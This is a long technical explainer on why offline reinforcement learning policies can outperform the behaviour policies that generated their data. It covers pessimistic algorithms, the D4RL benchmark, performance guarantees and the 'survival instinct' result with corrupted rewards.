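# When offline reinforcement learning outperforms the behaviour policy that generated its data

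## Offline reinforcement learning and the result to be explained

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try actions out while it learns. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. Researchers use it where trials are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of such data, including patients' treatment histories, logged conversations between a business and its customers, and a robot's stored attempts at earlier tasks.

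A program trained only on recordings of people or other programs often ends up performing better than they did. On some datasets, this happens even after an experimenter has overwritten the recorded rewards with zeros or noise.

### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action $a$ (the forces it applies at the joints). It receives a number, the reward $r(s,a)$, and passes to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A trajectory is one run of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones:

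$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Two functions do most of the work. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards if $\pi$ chooses every action. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. The difference $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. An agent that knew the Q values of the best possible policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state, and those values satisfy a recursive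 equation:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

Q-learning turns this equation into a training procedure. For each observed step, the algorithm uses its current estimates to compute the right-hand side, which is called the target. It then adjusts its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target. Modern versions compute the estimates with a neural network, which can also give values for state-action pairs that were not in its training data.

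In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps gathering new data as its policy changes. In the offline setting, the algorithm has only a fixed dataset collected by an existing policy (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). This behaviour policy may be a mixture, such as several programs or one program at several stages of its training. The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs that the collection process can produce.

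Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use such data. It applies supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, and ignores the rewards. Murphy counts cloning as a very simple offline method, and benchmark tables often list it among the others, but here it is the baseline for comparison. Offline reinforcement learning in the narrower sense uses the rewards and aims for a high return. To get a higher return than the data, the policy has to act differently from the data in some states. Levine and colleagues observe that every improvement therefore involves a "what if" question about what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

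### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed dataset

In principle, Q-learning can learn from recorded data alone. Its update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of who chose the action, so one could fill the algorithm's memory with the dataset and remove the step that gathers new experience. In practice, this often works poorly because of the maximum in the update's target.

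The dataset covers only the actions that the behaviour policy took. The maximum runs over all actions in $s'$, including those the behaviour policy never took there. For these, the network extrapolates, with no data to correct its errors. Some of the extrapolated values are too low and others too high, and taking the maximum favours those that are too high.

Suppose a state has ten possible actions, each with a true value of 5, and the data cover two of them. The estimates for those two are close to 5, while the other eight range from 2 to 9. The target for the preceding state uses the highest estimate, so it contains $0.99 \times 9 = 8.91$ instead of 4.95. The next round of updates carries this error into the target for the state before that. Discounting shrinks the error slightly at each step back, but each step can add a new error. If every update overestimates by the same amount, the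 total error can approach $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount, or 100 times at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Online, the same mistake repairs itself. The agent tries the overrated action, gets a disappointing reward, and the estimate falls. Offline, nobody tries the action, so the estimate stays where it is and the policy, which training pushes towards high values, learns to choose exactly the actions whose values are most inflated. Levine and colleagues regard this as one of the largest practical obstacles to using value-based methods offline. (There is a further problem at deployment, when the finished policy wanders into states the data do not contain. During training, though, the algorithm evaluates Q only at recorded states, so it is the untried actions that corrupt the values.)

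Kumar and colleagues showed the damage in 2019 by running soft actor-critic on fixed data for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Soft actor-critic is an online method that trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a Q network (the critic). The policy's return first rose and then dropped sharply as training went on. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the drop, which suggests that the cause was not overfitting, where a model memorises a small sample. Levine and colleagues reproduce the experiment in their review.

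Better demonstrations do not solve the problem either. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) points out that off-policy algorithms can produce diverging Q values even on expert trajectories. This fits the mechanism, because an expert who always does the same thing leaves almost every other action untried.

### Forms of pessimism

Offline algorithms avoid the problem through some form of pessimism. They assign low value to actions that the data cover poorly, or they keep the policy close to the recorded actions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes the common idea as optimising a lower bound on performance that penalises actions leading out of the data's support.

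One way is to put the penalty on the values. In a small problem with countable states, the algorithm can subtract an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the data, so that an action seen once loses ten times as much as an action seen a hundred times. With neural networks and continuous actions there is nothing to count, and the penalty has to take another form. CQL (conservative Q-learning) adds a term to the training loss that pushes down the values of actions the current policy favours and pushes up the values of the recorded ones:

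$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the new policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, and $\alpha$ sets how pessimistic the algorithm is. Where the two policies choose actions in the same way, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero. Methods that learn a simulator of the environment from the data apply the same idea to rewards. According to Murphy, MOPO reduces each reward by an estimate of the learned simulator's uncertainty at that point.

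A second family of methods constrains the policy instead of changing the learned values. TD3+BC adds a behaviour cloning term to the policy objective of TD3, a standard online actor-critic method, so that the policy is trained to choose actions that have high Q values and resemble the recorded ones. If the behaviour policy is poor, Levine and colleagues note, every policy close to it may be poor too. The definition of "close" also matters. Murphy gives the example of a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly at random. A policy forced to resemble it must stay fairly random, whereas a policy that only has to stay within its support can always choose the best action.

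A third approach avoids evaluating untried actions. IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates the value of a state from recorded actions alone, using a kind of average that gives more weight to better outcomes. It then clones the recorded actions, with more weight on those with a high advantage. Its updates never use the maximum over all actions, which caused the problem described above.

ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) achieves pessimism by training the policy against a critic. The critic is trained to choose, from the value functions that fit the data, one under which the policy does worst relative to the behaviour policy. If the policy still does better than the behaviour policy under that value function, it does better under every value function the critic could have chosen.

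All of these methods have a setting that controls the strength of the caution. They approach some form of behaviour cloning when it is strongest and ordinary Q-learning, with all its faults, when it is weakest.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the evidence about offline reinforcement learning comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets and matching simulators that Fu and colleagues published in 2020. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call it the field's default benchmark. In each of its most familiar tasks, a simulated body has to run forward: hopper (one leg), walker2d (two legs) or halfcheetah. The dataset names describe the skill of the behaviour policy that generated the data.

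- *Random*: the recordings come from a policy with random initial weights, and run to a million steps.
- *Medium*: Fu and colleagues trained a policy online with soft actor-critic, stopped the training early, and recorded a million steps of the half-trained result.
- *Medium-replay*: this set keeps everything the training run encountered on its way to the medium level, early failures included. It is much smaller, between about 100,000 and 200,000 steps.
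- *Medium-expert*: equal amounts of expert demonstrations and weaker data, two million steps altogether.
- *Expert*: expert behaviour only. The 2020 paper describes such sets for Adroit, a simulated robot hand, and the released collection also has them for the three runners.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and gets a reward only on arrival, while the recordings show it walking between other places. In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm must put several objects into a given arrangement, and the recordings come from human demonstrators.

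To compare tasks with different units of reward, Fu and colleagues convert returns into a normalized score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A policy that acts at random gets 0 and the reference expert gets 100, but a policy can score above 100 or below 0. For the three runners, the reference score comes from a soft actor-critic agent. For the kitchen and AntMaze, it is an estimate of the maximum possible score.

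Scores on this scale can mislead. D4RL depends on simulation software that nobody maintains any more, and Younis and colleagues have regenerated its tasks on current software and added a new collection of running data with new experts. These experts earn 1.34 times the return of D4RL's on halfcheetah and 1.49 times on walker2d, so a score of 100 on these tasks represents a better runner in the new collection. Younis and colleagues also report the best checkpoint reached during training, which they acknowledge is optimistic. Someone with only the data could not pick that checkpoint, because finding it requires trials in the simulator. Fu and colleagues raised the same concern about tuning an algorithm's settings through online trials, and set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final measurement.

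### Four senses of "outperforms"

The claim that an offline policy outperforms its data can mean four things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

Outperforming the behaviour policy can mean achieving a higher return than the average trajectory in the dataset. In an invented dataset where half of the trajectories score 40 and the other half 100, the average is 70. An agent that copies only the better half scores 100, 30 points above the average, without learning any behaviour that isn't already in the data. A medium-replay dataset allows the same kind of improvement, because the early failures bring the average far below what the last recorded policy could achieve.

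Outperforming the behaviour policy can mean earning a higher return than a clone trained to imitate it. A clone that reproduced the frequency of every action in every state would earn the average return of the data, so beating it would be the same as beating the behaviour policy. Real clones, however, make mistakes, and a small mistake can take the clone into a state that the data do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. Levine and colleagues cite a result showing that, even when every recorded action is optimal, the upper bound on a clone's expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. The bound would grow only linearly if the learner could get the correct actions for the states it reaches. An offline policy can therefore beat a clone and still fall short of the behaviour policy.

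The offline methods' lead over the clone depends heavily on the task. On the medium hopper data in the new collection, Younis and colleagues measured 94.5 for the clone and between 94.0 and 94.7 for CQL, TD3+BC and IQL. The clone was already within a few points of the expert, which left little room for improvement. On the largest of the ball-navigation mazes, the clone scored 42.3, IQL 43.3, TD3+BC 80.1, and AWAC, which clones actions in proportion to their estimated value, 111.8. Each figure averages only three training runs, so small differences are not meaningful, but the leads of TD3+BC and AWAC on the maze are large.

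The third comparison is with the best single trajectory in the data. It pits an average against a maximum, and the maximum partly reflects luck: among a thousand runs of a mediocre policy, a few will start from a convenient position and go unusually well. To beat the best run reliably, an agent usually needs stitching, that is, combining parts of different trajectories into a course of action that no single one contains. Fu and colleagues illustrate it with one recording that goes from A to B and another that goes from B to C, from which an agent can work out how to get from A to C. They built the "mixed" kitchen dataset to require this. No trajectory in it completes the whole task, so an agent that does complete it has beaten every recording. (Younis and colleagues use the names "mixed" and "partial" the other way round, which matters to anyone comparing the two sets of scores.)

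The last comparison is with the best policy that contributed to the data. When one policy generated all the data, as in a medium dataset, beating the best policy is the same as beating the average. In a mixture of better and worse policies, it is harder. In the invented example above, the agent would have to score more than 100, which it cannot do just by selecting between the two halves of the data.

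In the first tests on D4RL, Fu and colleagues found that the algorithms of the time matched the behaviour policy on expert data and outperformed it on suboptimal data from a trained policy. However, the algorithms did not reliably match the better half of a mixed dataset. On the medium-expert mixtures, which included a million steps from an expert, they did roughly as well as on medium data alone, except on hopper.

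### The puzzle

The result to be explained has two parts. The first is that an offline policy often outperforms the policy that generated its data, in the last and hardest sense as well as the first. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports an extreme case in which CQL can train an agent that runs at about the medium level using only recordings of a purely random policy. Nothing in those recordings looks like running, and cloning them would produce another random policy.

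Taken alone, this result is surprising but easy to explain, because the algorithm uses the rewards in the recordings and clones do not. The second step shows that this explanation is not enough. Li and colleagues distinguish, in effect, between the true reward, by which they judge a policy, and the data reward, which is whatever the dataset contains. They replaced the data reward with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward, and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data. On the hopper datasets, policies trained by ATAC with these wrong rewards often did significantly better than both the behaviour policy and its clone, and in some cases better than policies trained with the true reward. These policies also kept the hopper on its foot for longer. Li and colleagues saw similar effects with CQL, IQL and other algorithms, on dozens of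 datasets.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has the same return, so maximising return alone gives no basis for choosing running over falling. If the reward is negated, falling earns a higher return than running. Theory at the time did little to explain the result, because guarantees for offline reinforcement learning assumed that the reward in the data was the true one, and guarantees for offline imitation, which needs no reward, covered only matching the behaviour policy.

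There are three possible explanations. The first is that the algorithm uses the reward to learn which actions lead to higher returns and shifts the policy towards them. The second is that pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay within the data's support in the long run, which Li and colleagues call the survival instinct. In many datasets, staying within the support already goes with doing well, a property they call positive data bias. The third is that these methods are a form of selective cloning, imitating the better part of the data and dropping the rest.

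All three explanations can be true at once, in proportions that vary by dataset, but they lead to different predictions about the altered rewards. A gain from picking out high-reward actions or imitating high-return trajectories should disappear when noise replaces the reward, while a gain from caution should survive.

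## First explanation: the reward singles out better actions

The standard explanation is that the data contain better and worse actions, and a learner can use the rewards to tell them apart. For example, a half-trained hopper pushes off a little differently on each stride, and some pushes carry it further than others. A learner that identifies the better pushes can make them on every stride, whereas behaviour cloning reproduces the whole mixture.

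### The performance difference lemma

A short identity, the performance difference lemma, puts this into mathematics. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it to Howard's work of 1960 and a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. For a new policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, with $J$ standing for expected return,

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\beta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\Big[A^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)\Big]$$

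The left-hand side is the gain in return. On the right, $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of time the new policy spends in state $s$, with later steps weighted less because of the discount. $A^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ over the behaviour policy's average choice in that state. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts the per-step average into a total for the trajectory.

So a policy beats the behaviour policy if, in the states it visits itself, it picks actions with positive advantage. The proof, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives in a few lines, follows the new policy through one trajectory. The expected advantage of its action at step $t$ is the expectation of

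$$r_t + \gamma V^{\pi_\beta}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi_\beta}(s_t)$$

If we multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and add up the steps, the value of each later state appears twice, with a plus sign at one step and a minus sign at the next, and cancels. This leaves the new policy's return minus $V^{\pi_\beta}(s_0)$, the return the behaviour policy would have earned from the same starting state.

The behaviour policy's own advantages average zero in every state. If its actions in a state differ in value, at least one must be better than average, and a learner that always picks that one improves on the behaviour policy. This improvement therefore requires the behaviour policy to take different actions in the same state, since otherwise there is nothing to compare.

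The states on the right-hand side of the lemma are those the new policy visits. *Muesli* (2021) points out that high advantages across the old policy's states are therefore not enough to guarantee an improvement. A change of policy can send the agent more often into a state where it has had no training, and it may lose more there than it gained on the way.

### Ten decisions

Take a task with ten successive decisions. Each one offers a right action, worth 1, and a wrong action, worth 0, and there is no discounting. The behaviour policy chooses at random, so it is right half the time and averages 5. A clone that samples its actions in the recorded proportions averages 5 as well. (A clone that always takes the more frequent action does no better on average, since chance decides which action is ahead.)

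Suppose the dataset contains 200 trajectories. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing no mistakes. The best of the 200 scores 9 in about 71% of such datasets, 10 in about 18%, and 8 or less in the rest. An agent that replayed the best trajectory would therefore usually score 9.

A learner that compares the two actions at each decision does better, scoring 10 even if nobody recorded a perfect run. It has about a hundred recordings of each action at each decision and finds that one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. In the terms of the lemma, each right action has an advantage of 0.5 over the average choice, and the ten advantages add up to the 5-point gap between the behaviour policy and the learner.

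This works even if the recordings contain only the final score. Trajectories with the right action at, say, the third decision score one point more on average than those with the wrong one. The other nine decisions add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, but with a hundred trajectories in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.21, so a gap of one point is easy to detect.

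The learner outperforms the best recorded trajectory by a larger margin on longer tasks. With thirty decisions, the best of 200 trajectories typically scores 22 or 23, while a learner that sees the reward for each decision still gets all thirty right.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a very similar task, with one state and two actions, to show why comparing state by state matters. Importance sampling, an older technique, evaluates a new policy by weighting each whole trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. For the policy that is always right, a flawless ten-decision trajectory gets a weight of 1,024 and every other trajectory gets zero. Most datasets of 200 trajectories contain no flawless one, and from those the technique would estimate the perfect policy's return as zero.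 The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task, which Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon. Value functions avoid this because the different trajectories pass through the same few states.

### Stitching

In the ten-decision task, a trajectory could have scored 10 by luck. On some tasks, no recorded trajectory scores close to what a learner can achieve by combining parts of different trajectories.

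A map might have two recorded routes. One runs from the start to a bridge and then to a quarry. The other runs from the harbour to the same bridge and then to the goal, where there is a reward of 1. Neither runs from the start to the goal. The first route has a return of zero, so selecting whole routes by their return would discard it, along with the only information about how to leave the start.

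Q-learning keeps it. At the bridge, the data contain two actions, and their values are 0 for the turn towards the quarry and 1 for the turn towards the goal. The target for the step from the start to the bridge uses the higher of the two. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that step gets a value of 0.9, and the learner goes from the start to the bridge and then on to the goal. (One step of improvement on the behaviour policy's own values finds the same route here, because the turn towards the goal is already the better one.)

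The reward contributes less than the story suggests, because a clone that looks only at the current state copies both turns at the bridge equally often and so reaches the goal half the time without any reward. But with five such crossings in a row, the clone would reach the goal only once in 32 attempts on average, while the learner would reach it every time.

Stitching also depends on what counts as the same state. Suppose the first traveller reached the bridge with an empty tank and the second with a full one. If the recorded state leaves out fuel, the combined route may fail halfway to the goal.

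The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) cites D4RL results in which offline methods did considerably better than cloning on tasks that need stitching. It also lists four studies in which cloning, or cloning only the best trajectories, did better on other tasks.

### Single-policy concentrability

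Both examples work because the data cover the actions that the better policy takes. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this coverage with a number they call single-policy concentrability. For a policy $\pi$, it is the smallest constant $C^{\pi}$ for which

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{\pi} \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

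Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the (discounted) share of steps in which $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of such steps in the data distribution. The constant is 1 if the data come from $\pi$ itself, and infinite if $\pi$ ever takes an action that the data distribution cannot produce.

In the ten-decision task, the perfect policy spends a tenth of its steps on each right action, and each right action makes up a twentieth of the data, so the constant is 2. It is also 2 on the map, where the route from start to goal has two legs, each making up half of the route and a quarter of the recorded steps. The constant is small even though no recorded trajectory follows the route, because it measures how well the data covers single steps.

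Much of the earlier theory made the far stronger assumption that the ratio is bounded for every possible policy. Suppose each of the ten decisions had a third option that nobody tried. The constant for the perfect policy would still be 2, but the constant for a policy that picks the third option would be infinite, so the older theorems would no longer apply. With pessimism, the data need to cover only a single good policy for the theory to hold.

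### How far the learner can fall below the behaviour policy

A hospital considering new treatment rules will first want to know that they are no worse than its current ones. Guarantees of this kind are called safe policy improvement.

SPIBB, the algorithm introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), copies the behaviour policy where data are scarce. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and keeps the behaviour policy's probabilities for pairs below a threshold. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value. For example, suppose the behaviour policy chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last two are rare in the data. The new policy keeps the 0.2 and the 0.1 and puts the other 0.7 on whichever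 of the first two has the higher estimated value.

With high probability, the new policy then falls short of the behaviour policy by at most a certain margin. This margin is an error term minus the improvement that the algorithm measures in a model built from the data. The error term shrinks with the square root of the threshold. A higher threshold makes the result safer but leaves fewer actions that the algorithm may change.

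Such bounds require too much data to be practical. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result that requires a minimum count for every state-action pair. For a problem with ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, that formula requires about 17 million recordings of each pair to ensure, with 95% confidence, a shortfall of at most 1. In practice, SPIBB's users set the minimum count by hand. Laroche and colleagues tested the method on small problems with 100,000 random datasets, and SPIBB did better than its competitors both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

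SPIBB needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are often unknown when people made the decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proved that a version of the guarantee still holds when the algorithm estimates those probabilities from the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual limit, so the policy may change more where the estimates are more certain.

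ATAC, the method that trains a policy against a hostile critic, comes with a guarantee that extends to neural networks, at least in theory. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove it with the performance difference lemma in mirror image:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\beta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\Big]$$

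$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that the new policy would choose in $s$. The states now come from the data, but the values are those of the new policy, which are unknown. The critic therefore chooses a value function to minimise the bracket plus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for fitting the recorded rewards and transitions badly. The true value function is one of the candidates and has no penalty, so this minimum can never exceed the true gain. The policy maximises this lower bound. A policy that copies the behaviour policy makes the bracket exactly zero, whatever function the critic chooses, so the maximum is at least zero, and so is the true gain of the chosen policy.

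This holds for any $\beta \ge 0$. With a finite dataset, the policy can perform worse than the behaviour policy, but the gap shrinks as the dataset grows, provided that $\beta$ grows more slowly than the number of samples. The proof assumes that the critic's candidate functions include the true value function and that the policy network can represent the behaviour policy.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a variant that is cautious about the policy's absolute return rather than its lead over the behaviour policy. Some of their normalized scores, each the median of ten runs, were these:

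| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Clone | ATAC | Absolute variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, medium-replay | 14.9 | 11.8 | 102.5 | 102.1 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 11.3 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| hopper, medium | 44.2 | 29.0 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 35.8 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Adroit hammer, human | 25.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Adroit relocate, human | 86.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

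The first row shows an improvement in the strictest sense, because ATAC scored more than twice as high as the best policy that generated the data. That policy scores about 44, the medium level for hopper. On the halfcheetah mixture, the absolute variant fell well below the behaviour policy but ATAC did not, which is what the theory would suggest.

The last two rows look like a violation of the guarantee. On the human demonstrations, ATAC ended up far below the people who made them. The likeliest reason is that the guarantee's conditions fail there. The bound is loose when data are scarce, and a person may act on things that the recorded state leaves out, in which case no policy that sees only the state can reproduce the behaviour. The clone did just as badly on these two tasks, which fits both reasons. (The clone figures come from earlier papers, and Cheng and colleagues chose $\beta$ for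 each dataset with trials in the simulator, so the table flatters ATAC somewhat.)

### How close the learner comes to the best covered policy

Matching the behaviour policy is a modest aim. The other kind of guarantee compares the learner with the best policy, or with any policy the data cover.

Comparing average rewards does not reliably single out the better actions, even among those in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a single decision in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up more than 90% of the data. Each of the other actions gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these appears only once in the data and gives 1, its average is 1, so the learner chooses it over the best action. They prove that for any dataset size, there is a problem of this type in which the learner's reward still falls well short of the best action's on average.

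Their remedy is the count-based penalty that pessimistic methods use in small problems. With ten actions and a confidence setting of $\delta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.05 for an action recorded 900 times and 1.63 for an action recorded once. This lowers the best action's score to about 0.45 and the lucky one's to −0.63. The resulting policy does nearly as well as any action the data cover, with an expected loss of roughly $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/N}$ for a dataset of size $N$ (ignoring a logarithm). Quadrupling the data halves the loss, and an action that is half as common in the data needs twice as much data for the same loss.

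Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step $h$, it estimates the value of every action from the recorded rewards and the values it has already computed for the next step. It then subtracts an error bar $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, which is wide where data are scarce, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. If the error bars are valid, meaning that with high probability they are at least as large as the true estimation errors everywhere, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

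$$V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The left-hand side is what the learner loses compared with the best possible policy $\pi^*$ over the $H$ steps of the task. The right-hand side adds up the error bars along the best policy's path. The factor of 2 arises because the estimate for a good action can be too low by up to $\Gamma$ from unlucky sampling, and the algorithm subtracts another $\Gamma$ by design.

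The bound does not depend on uncertainty away from the best policy's path. The data can be arbitrarily thin on bad actions, because the penalty keeps the learner from overestimating them. Uncertainty on the path does reduce the guaranteed performance, and for problems with a linear structure Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this loss, up to factors that depend on the size of the problem.

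Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for ATAC, which holds against any comparison policy. Apart from optimisation error, the gap consists of a term proportional to $\sqrt{C}/N^{1/3}$, where $C$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy, and a term for any part of that policy's behaviour that the data do not cover. Unlike the guarantee against falling below the behaviour policy, this result requires $\beta$ to be the right size.

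Extra data do not help a clone in the same way. Kumar and colleagues derive a bound for cloning in which one term depends only on how far the data are from optimal, so adding trajectories does not change it. In the ten-decision task, a clone trained on a million trajectories still averages 5.

### What the explanation requires

The explanation requires data that cover the better actions, but not necessarily good trajectories. The behaviour policy in the ten-decision task is completely random, and its recordings are enough for a perfect score. Similarly, CQL could learn to run at about the medium level from random recordings because some of the million random steps are useful and the rewards identify them.

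The learner must also estimate values well enough to rank the actions, which is harder with a neural network than with a table of counts. In ordinary supervised learning, it is enough that the network can represent the right answer, but Jiang and Xie stress that this is often insufficient in reinforcement learning. Many guarantees, including ATAC's comparison with any covered policy, also assume that the network can represent the targets the algorithm computes from any of the network's possible value functions. Otherwise each round of training may add an error that the next round builds on.

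Finally, the explanation requires a reward that carries information about the task. If the rewards in the ten-decision data are all replaced with zeros, both actions look equally good at every decision, so the learner breaks ties arbitrarily and averages 5. With random rewards, it picks whichever action received the higher ones and again averages 5. With negated rewards, it picks the wrong action at all ten decisions and scores 0. The guarantees remain valid in all three cases, but they apply to the altered reward, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the negated rewards may be nearly the worst possible for the true ones.

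Li and colleagues' hopper results do not follow this pattern. The performance difference lemma still applies, since it is an identity. A policy that beats the behaviour policy on the true reward must be choosing actions with positive true advantage, whatever rewards it was trained on. But the standard explanation cannot account for how the learner found those actions. ATAC's guarantee comes closest, because it holds even at $\beta = 0$, where the algorithm ignores the rewards and becomes a form of imitation. However, that guarantee only ensures that the policy does no worse than the behaviour policy, and many of the hopper policies trained on wrong rewards did much better.

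## Second explanation: caution, with data that already leans towards success

Li and colleagues attribute the hopper results to how the recordings end. The simulator stops the episode when the hopper falls, so the data contain nothing about what comes after a fall. A pessimistic learner gives low values to whatever it has no data on, so it avoids actions that lead to a fall. Staying upright is most of what the hopper needs to do to score well, and the learner can achieve that without using the rewards.

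### Two actions and a fall

A task with one state and two recorded actions is enough to show the effect. "Left" leads to a fall, where the recording stops. "Right" leads back to the same state, so an agent can keep choosing it forever. The true reward is 1 per step until the fall. The discount factor is 0.9, and the learner assigns a value of −20 to any state with no recorded action.

The −20 comes from a rule that Li and colleagues used for ATAC. If no reward is lower than −1, the worst possible return is $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, and they let the critic's values fall to twice that.

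The value of each action is its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state:

| Reward in the data | Value outside the data | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per step | −20 | −18 | 0 |
| −1 per step (the true reward negated) | −20 | −19 | −10 |
| −1 per step | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With zero rewards, left is worth $0.9 \times (-20) = -18$ and right is worth 0. With negated rewards, left is worth $-1 - 18 = -19$, and right gives a reward of −1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of −10. In both cases the learner always goes right and earns a true return of 10, the highest possible.

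Now suppose the behaviour policy went left 70% of the time. A clone of it then has a 70% chance of falling at each choice. Going right brings it back to the same choice, so only 2.7% of its runs survive three choices. Its average true return is about 1.4. The learner's return is seven times higher, even though it was trained on rewards that were the exact opposite of the true ones.

The last row of the table shows how much pessimism is needed. If the value outside the data is only −10, a fall looks no worse than an endless series of bad steps, so the two actions have equal value. The value outside the data has to be lower than the worst return available inside it, and by some margin if the reward favours the fatal step. If left had a reward of 1 and right had a reward of −1, the outside value would have to be below about −12.2. At −20, right would still have the higher value, at −10 compared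 with −17 for left.

### The constrained problem

To state this in general, write $J_f(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of a quantity $f$ along the trajectories of policy $\pi$. Then $J_r(\pi)$ is the true return, and $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the return measured by the data reward $\tilde r$. As before, $\mu$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. Let the cost $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 if $\mu(s,a) = 0$, meaning that the pair lies outside the support, and 0 otherwise. According to Li and colleagues, a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

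$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_\mu}(\pi) \le 0$$

The cost is never negative, so only policies that never leave the support satisfy the constraint. Among those, the learner looks for the one with the highest data reward. In the example, "always right" is the only policy that qualifies, so the data reward doesn't affect the choice.

The learner differs from a clone because its constraint applies to the whole future. "Left" is a recorded action, so a clone that takes only recorded actions will still take it, and one step later it will be in a state with no recorded action to copy. The survival instinct is the learner's incentive to avoid such states. If every recording ran to its natural end, without timeouts or interventions, a clone would also stay inside the data.

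This constraint is a side effect of the guarantee that a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. None of the algorithms contains it explicitly. The dataset includes rewards only for the recorded state-action pairs, so two reward functions that agree on those pairs and differ everywhere else produce the same dataset, and therefore the same learned policy. If the guarantee holds for one reward function, it must also hold for the other.

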